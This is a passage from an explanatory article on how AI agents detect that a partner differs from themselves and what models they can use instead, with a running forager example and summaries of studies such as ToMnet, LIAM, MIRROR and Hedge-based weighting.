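All three drones did about equally well when people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about. In another set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own goal sooner, while both of the others came closer to the person. In the case closest to the truffle problem, people walked to a place that was not on the drone's list of goals. The three drones kept similar distances from the person, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds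 faster.

Bobu and colleagues extended the method to a robot that is also unsure of the goal. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal and β, and it raises an alarm if the most likely value of β is below a threshold for every goal. At β = 0 the predictions are the same for every goal, so the person's behaviour no longer shifts the robot's belief between goals. Ana needed this when she became 89% sure of nuts. The scale of the rewards must be fixed, because doubling all rewards and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

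In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had a list of three possible goals: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the robot's list, β was low for every goal.

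Two variations were less successful. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot expected them to lower it at once, but most lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration seemed to fit poorly even though the goal was on the robot's list. The robot identified the goal when it had all 12 demonstrations. More demonstrations can correct a false alarm like this, but they can correct a false match like the one with the laptop only if some of them distinguish the two goals.

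Bobu and colleagues also tested whether detecting a poor fit improves the robot's behaviour. Another 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the feature that people were correcting was missing from the robot's list. When it was missing, a robot with a fixed β learned the wrong things about other features. The new robot estimated β from how efficient each push was. If a person pushed much harder than necessary to produce the change that the robot could recognise, the push was probably about something else, and the robot mostly ignored it. The new robot still couldn't learn the missing feature, but its final behaviour was significantly closer to what people wanted in the tasks where the feature was missing, and no worse in the others.

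Ana can use a related measure to score each goal on her list. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, using whichever β works best. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

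If Ben scores close to 0 for berries, nuts and mushrooms, none of them explains what he does. A high score can mean that he avoids something, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for behaviour that does worse than chance. Ana would want to do that so that she doesn't conclude Ben likes nuts when he reliably avoids them.

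### When a familiar partner changes

An agent whose model of another was once accurate may trust it for too long after the other changes. Suppose Ana's model gives each of Ben's first 100 moves a probability of 0.60, but his behavior then changes and the model gives each new move a probability of only 0.10. If she compares her model with random choice over his whole history, she will need to see 159 of the new moves before random choice becomes the more likely explanation.

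CUSUM, a classical method for detecting change, avoids this by discarding old successes. Ana keeps a running total C and updates it after each move:

C ← max(0, C + log(P_random / P_self))

Each well-predicted move lowers the total, but never below zero. Each of the new moves adds log 2, so the total reaches log 16 after four of them, however good Ben's record was. She has to balance speed against false alarms when setting the threshold, because a lower one detects a change sooner but is more likely to be crossed by chance. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses change detection to signal that an agent should be cautious about its past experience, and leaves the response to another part of the system.

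In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026), trust declines more slowly. The agent plays an investment game with four partners, who either cooperate or defect, and it keeps a separate confidence level for each. Its confidence changes in proportion to log(p/0.5), where p is the probability it gave to the partner's actual response, so confidence rises only when p is above 0.5. The changes are gradual, and after a reliable partner suddenly betrayed it, the agent's old confidence continued to affect its decisions.

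The agent's confidence depended on whether it could predict a partner, and hardly at all on whether the partner was good for it. With other factors held constant, confidence had a correlation of −0.66 with how surprising the partner's responses were and only 0.09 with the payoff. Ana needs a measure of predictability rather than payoff, because a partner who always defects may still fit her model perfectly. Combining the evidence from all four partners weakened the correlation with surprise to −0.45, which is a reason for Ana to judge Ben on his own record.

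Other recent systems detect unfamiliar situations, which is slightly different from detecting an agent unlike oneself. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) describes agents that compress and reconstruct what the group observes. They flag a situation as unfamiliar when the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above its training average. This method detected groups larger than any in training and an agent that was receiving pure noise. It might not detect an agent that looks normal but has a different goal, such as a cook who wants tomato soup.

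In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents sorted tasks into classes they had learned in training. They assigned unfamiliar tasks to the closest class, the same error Ana makes when she classifies truffles as nuts. Their confidence was low enough for a threshold of, say, 50% to catch an unfamiliar task only when it resembled none of the classes.

The negotiation study by Li and colleagues showed that asking a language model how sure it is doesn't work well. Models that took part in the negotiation were no more accurate about a partner's priorities than outsiders who read the transcript.

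### Choosing a test

The table compares the tests as Ana might use them.

| Test | Evidence needed | Common cause of false alarms | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with random choice | A few moves, if her predictions are much worse than chance | Ben changes his goal midway | Any difference that leaves her predictions no worse than chance |
| Comparison with a learned model | Repeated visits to similar situations | Small, harmless habits, after long observation | Differences in situations that have not come up |
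| Hypothesis test | A few moves for a large difference, thousands for a small one | Ben has misread Ana's goal | Differences that her scores ignore or that only probing would reveal |
| Confidence parameter β | A few moves | Ben pursues a familiar goal clumsily | A new goal that resembles a familiar one |

Neither the confidence parameter nor the comparison with random choice detects Ben's fear of the dark. If he wanted mushrooms, Ana would expect him to have no preference between the two paths, so every value of β gives the sunny path a probability of 0.5. His behaviour therefore gives her no reason to lower β for mushrooms, and the alarm doesn't go off because it requires a low β for every goal. The learned model and the hypothesis test can both detect this error, so it makes sense for Ana to use β for quick adjustments and run a slower test in the background.

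Ana also can't tell from an alarm what is wrong. Ben may have a goal that isn't on her list, or he may be unable to climb. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that partners can differ in skill and physical ability as well as in preferences, and that such differences may emerge only through repeated interaction. Not every difference matters, either. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy describe conditions under which an agent can still complete its task optimally with an inaccurate model of the others. With enough data, the hypothesis test may reject a model whose errors would never change what Ana does.

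None of these tests will help if the truffles grow beside the nut trees and Ben walks to them exactly as Ana would walk to the nuts. A self-model that fits his behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about his goal, just as EMOTE could predict another agent's route by treating a useless button as a treat. Ana could watch him in a part of the forest where nuts and truffles grow far apart. Otherwise she has to rely on the score at nightfall. If she likes berries and the basket holds ten berries and four nuts, the score will be 14 if Ben likes nuts and 6 if he doesn't. One score of 6 shows that she was wrong about him that day. If she keeps being wrong on days when she was almost certain, something is probably missing from her list.

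## What can an agent use in place of a copy of itself?

Suppose Ana's tests have convinced her that Ben isn't like her. She still has to decide whether to pick up the nut. She could learn how foragers behave by watching many of them, correct her self-model where it goes wrong, or shift her trust between several models. She could also choose actions that are safe whatever Ben wants.

### Learning from other agents

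In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an observer that learns about agents only by watching them. They object that Self Other-Modeling (SOM) treats other agents as "functionally identical to oneself". That description is a little too strong, because SOM lets other agents have different goals.

The observer, ToMnet, combines three neural networks. A character network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a mental-state network does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction network uses both lists and the current state to predict the agent's next action and which object it will eventually take. ToMnet is trained on many agents in turn, predicting each one's behavior from a few observations. It learns what agents generally do and how to tell them apart quickly. It never acts in the grid, so it has no policy of its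 own to project onto other agents.

In one experiment, each agent had its own fixed rewards for four objects in a small maze. ToMnet received one move from each of up to ten earlier episodes and predicted the agents' behavior about as well as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which has a built-in assumption about how agents choose. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect ToMnet to need more data than the Bayesian method when that assumption is true, but ToMnet can also learn about agents for which the assumption is false.

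For example, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step, so they usually took the nearest object. When ToMnet was shown an agent walking a long way to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object again. When the agent had taken the nearest one, ToMnet's predictions about the agent's preferences were less certain. Ana would need similar caution about what Ben likes when he walks past a nut tree, because he can't climb. She could learn this caution by watching other foragers who can't climb.

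ToMnet also learned to predict agents trained by reinforcement learning. It observed 120 agents, some blind, some with sight but no memory, and some with both sight and memory. It then predicted the behavior of another 120 from new training runs and identified each one's type without labels. It split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that followed walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left. A self-model with one of these habits could easily misread an agent with the other.

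But the new agents were all of the same three types. An extended version of *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes what happens when the types change, using agents that pick among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent repeats a single action. In another, the agents' choices are much more varied. ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents from one population and came close to the ideal Bayesian prediction for it. After seeing an agent go left once, the ideal probability that it will go left again is

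(1 + α)/(1 + 5α)

where α describes the population. For the repetitive agents α is 0.01, which gives 96%, and for the varied ones α is 3, which gives 25%. An observer that has learned from repetitive agents will therefore be far too confident about a varied one.

So with a learned model, Ana assumes that Ben is like the foragers she has watched instead of like herself. This is safer if she has watched many different foragers. ToMnet handled both populations after training on a mixture of them.

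### Recognising a partner during play

ToMnet sees the whole maze and every move it needs to interpret, but an agent that is busy with its own task may see much less. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method for this case, called LIAM, in 2021. An encoder network turns the agent's own observations and actions into a representation of its partner. During training, a decoder network has to reconstruct what the partner saw and did from that representation. The loss at each step is

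(ô − o)² − log π̂(a)

where o and a are the partner's real observation and action, ô is the reconstructed observation, and π̂(a) is the probability that the decoder gave to the action. The agent discards the decoder after training and uses the representation to choose its own actions. Ana would need access to Ben's view while she was learning, but not afterwards.

In one game, each player sees the other's colour but not its own, and has to find the landmark that matches its own colour. After ten steps, LIAM could identify its own colour and its partner's actions with over 90% accuracy. In each of the three test games, LIAM's reward either nearly matched that of an agent that could see its partner's observations and actions, or was closer to it than to the reward of an agent with no explicit model.

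*Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for the partner's view during training. Its network learns to give similar representations to two clips from the same episode and different ones to clips from different episodes. In a chase game, the network's accuracy at predicting the other agents' actions rose from about 20%, no better than chance, to 50% by the tenth step and over 70% after the thirtieth.

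Both groups tested their agents with the same ten partner policies, or teams of policies, that they had used in training. Their results show that an agent can quickly recognise a partner it has trained with, but not whether it can understand a new one.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested unfamiliar partners. They argue that an agent trained with a large pool of partners often settles on one compromise strategy, so they trained a specialist for each group of similar partners. They measured the similarity of two pairs of agents, A and B, by exchanging partners between them:

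s(A, B) = (total score after the exchange)/(total score before it)

If two pairs each score 100 before exchanging partners and 20 after, the similarity is 40/200, or 0.2. Differences in habits affect the similarity only if they affect the score.

During play, a network infers the partner's intentions from its behaviour, and the agent uses the specialist for the closest group. In Overcooked, this worked better than a single agent trained with the whole pool, and its advantage grew with the size of the pool. Still, Ni and colleagues had to list the possible intentions, such as picking up an onion, by hand, so a goal can be missing from the list, as truffles were from Ana's.

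### Correcting the self-model

A model learned only from other agents doesn't use what Ana already knows about gathering food. *MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) keeps the self-model and learns only how the other agent differs from it. The robot first learns a task by reinforcement learning, then freezes its networks and adds small adjustable parts called implants. A perceptual implant removes whatever a person can't see. A policy implant changes how strongly the model favours each action. The robot adjusts only the implants, to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible.

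The robot uses the corrected model to decide what to tell the person. In a driving task, for example, it predicts what the driver will do with and without a warning, and weighs the benefit of each warning against the distraction it would cause.

With simulated people, the robot could learn a good model from only four recorded rounds. Chen and colleagues compared this model with one trained by behavioural cloning, which imitates a person's actions without a self-model. Behavioural cloning gave the highest probability to new actions by the same people, but MIRROR's model led to much more useful messages. A model's average accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent can plan with it.

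Twenty-one people then drove a simulated car through thick fog. The robot learned from six rounds per person, and its implants gave a good estimate of how far people could see. Drivers had fewer collisions with MIRROR's warnings than with warnings based on behavioural cloning or with no warnings. Fourteen drivers felt most comfortable with MIRROR. The other seven preferred a version that talked more because it tried to give them all the information the robot had.

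Ana could use a policy implant to allow for Ben's fear of the dark. She would take the sunny path with probability 0.1 if she wanted nuts and 0.5 if she wanted mushrooms. An implant that multiplies the odds of the sunny path by 81 changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.99. When Ben takes the sunny path, her odds that he wants mushrooms rather than nuts then rise by a factor of 1.1 instead of 5. The correction prevents her mistake, but she learns very little about his goal from his choice of path.

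To learn this implant, Ana needs to find out what Ben wanted on at least some mornings, perhaps from the score at nightfall. Otherwise, a taste for mushrooms explains his walks about as well as a fear of the dark. Chen and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity between differences in perception and differences in policy. They also expect the method to fail if the person is drastically different from the robot. Their implants don't change the goal, and in the driving study the robot and the driver had the same goal of getting through traffic safely.

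Mohamed and colleagues suggest correcting the reward function instead. An agent would use its own reward model as a first guess at another agent's, then revise the guess by inverse reinforcement learning. If Ana likes berries, she would first assume that Ben does too, then raise her estimate of how much he values nuts as he kept passing berries to reach them. Nobody has tested this proposal, and Ana would still need an assumption about how Ben chooses. It could help her infer an unfamiliar taste, but she might mistake his fear of the dark for a taste.

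*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes a similar sequence as a general principle. When a machine has no evidence about others, it should simulate them with its own reasoning, then keep updating its model of them from experience. This is a reasonable starting point for agents from the same population, but a poor one for a guard whose role is to stop the machine.

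### Shifting weight between models

Ana can keep several models of Ben instead of choosing one in advance, and trust each according to how well it has predicted him. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with language-model agents. In the paper's simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds, and each earns 5 points whenever their choices differ.

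The agents differ in how deeply they reason about each other. An order-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's choice. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order-0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner is order-1. Order-1 and order-2 agents make their predictions by running their own language model from the partner's position, so both use a form of self-model. Both players always receive the same reward, and the models have the same goals.

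Agents whose orders differed by one scored the maximum of 75. Two order-1 agents scored 0 because they reasoned in exactly the same way. After each failed round, each expected the other to switch, so it kept its own choice.

The adaptive agent predicts its partner's move with models of all three orders, and gives each model a weight w. One version updates the weights with a rule called Hedge:

w ← w · exp(−ℓ)

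The loss ℓ is 1 if the model's prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The agent then picks a model at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and acts on its prediction. If the weights start equal and only one model predicts correctly, the chance of picking that model rises to 58% after one move, 79% after two and 91% after three. Another version, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the model with the fewest mistakes.

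Follow-the-Leader scored 70 or 75 with every fixed-order partner, and Hedge scored between 70 and 73. But two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 with each other, while two Hedge agents scored 64 to 68. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to Hedge's random exploration, which helps it adjust to a partner that is also adapting.

They also tried mixed pairings in Overcooked that included a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents finished in 48 or 49 steps on average, while the fixed-order agents, which reason to a fixed depth, took 56 to 65. The reinforcement learning agent took 49, so the adaptive agents were faster than the fixed-order agents but not faster than every alternative.

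Ana could use the same rule with a more varied set of models, such as her self-model, a model learned from other foragers and random choice. But Hedge's weights, like any score that covers Ben's whole history, adapt slowly if he changes. Suppose her self-model correctly predicted his last 20 moves and the other two models got all of them wrong. If only the learned model is right from now on, its weight will take 20 more moves to catch up.

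*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that avoids this with a rule called fixed-share. The agent learns groups of partner strategies from recorded games and weights each group by how well it predicts the current partner's actions. After each update, fixed-share redistributes a small part of the total weight so that no group's weight gets too close to zero. If Ana divided 3% of the weight equally among her three models after every move, the learned model would have the most weight after four moves instead of 21. TALENTS did better than earlier methods with new human and computer partners in a demanding version of Overcooked.

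A set of models still can't represent a partner that none of them describes. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) argues that with a truly new partner, performance falls only to the level of the best response to the closest training strategy. That can still be a bad result, as when Ana took a taste for truffles to be a taste for nuts.

### Playing safe

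If Ana trusts none of her models, she can use maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. When she likes berries, picking one up earns a point whatever Ben wants. Picking up a nut could lose a point, while leaving it loses nothing, so she gathers only berries. She doesn't need to predict Ben, but she does need to know what she would score in each case.

Maximin prevents the truffle mistake, but it also gives up the benefit of understanding Ben. Suppose he takes the path that makes Ana's self-model 80% sure he wants nuts. Picking up the nut is worth 0.6 if he is like her and −1 if he wants truffles. If q is the probability that he is like her, given what she has seen, the nut is worth

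0.6q − (1 − q)

This is positive only when q is above 0.625. Below that, she does better to leave the nut, as maximin recommends.

Caution can lower agents' scores much more when two agents need to coordinate. Ni and colleagues use a game in which a sender sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals. The receiver either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0 points. The game lasts 16 rounds, and the receiver learns the number at the end of each round. Each pair of agents that trains together develops its own code.

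A maximin receiver always passes and scores 0. A receiver that always assumes senders use the same code it does guesses correctly a quarter of the time and averages −8. A better receiver passes the first time it sees each of three signals, remembers what each one meant and works out the fourth by elimination. It scores about 13 if the sender keeps to one code.

In the game with choices A and B, either choice could earn nothing, so maximin doesn't favor either. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 2.5 points per round against any partner that can't predict the coin. That comes to 37.5 points over the game, half of what a well-matched pair earns but far more than two order-1 agents get.

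Maximin is better suited to an opponent that benefits from Ana's losses, because it will try to bring about her worst outcome. The opponent also can't mislead Ana with deceptive early moves, since maximin doesn't depend on what the opponent appears to want. Papoudakis and colleagues leave the problem of protecting a learned model against deceptive agents to future work.

### Comparing the options

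The table includes the ordinary self-model for reference. The amounts of data come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed.

| Option | Needed in advance | Needed from a new partner | With a very unlike partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-model | The agent's own training | A few informative moves | Can become confident in a wrong goal |
| Learned model | Ten partner policies in some studies, 1,000 agents in another | From one move to a few dozen | Tends to treat it as a familiar type |
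| Corrected self-model | The agent's own training and a choice of what to correct | Four to six recorded rounds in MIRROR | Corrections may be too small or of the wrong kind |
| Weighted set | Several models | A few moves on which the models disagree | Follows the least inaccurate model |
| Maximin | The agent's payoff in every case | Nothing | Keeps its guaranteed minimum, if the list of cases is complete |

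Few studies directly compare these alternatives with a self-model. SOM outscored learned predictors in the games of Raileanu and colleagues, but those predictors had no explicit representation of goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't test ToMnet against SOM, and neither LIAM nor the method of Ma and colleagues was compared with a self-model. The Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues provides indirect evidence for learning from others, but it compared how well agents cooperated, not how well they inferred goals.

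Chen and colleagues compared a corrected self-model with models learned from scratch, but not with an uncorrected self-model. Their results therefore support starting from a self-model but don't show how much the corrections helped. Mu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between agents that always simulate a partner at one depth and agents that choose among three. Adjusting the depth of reasoning helped when the agents shared goals, but the results don't show whether it would help an agent whose partner has a different goal. None of these researchers compared a self-model with maximin.
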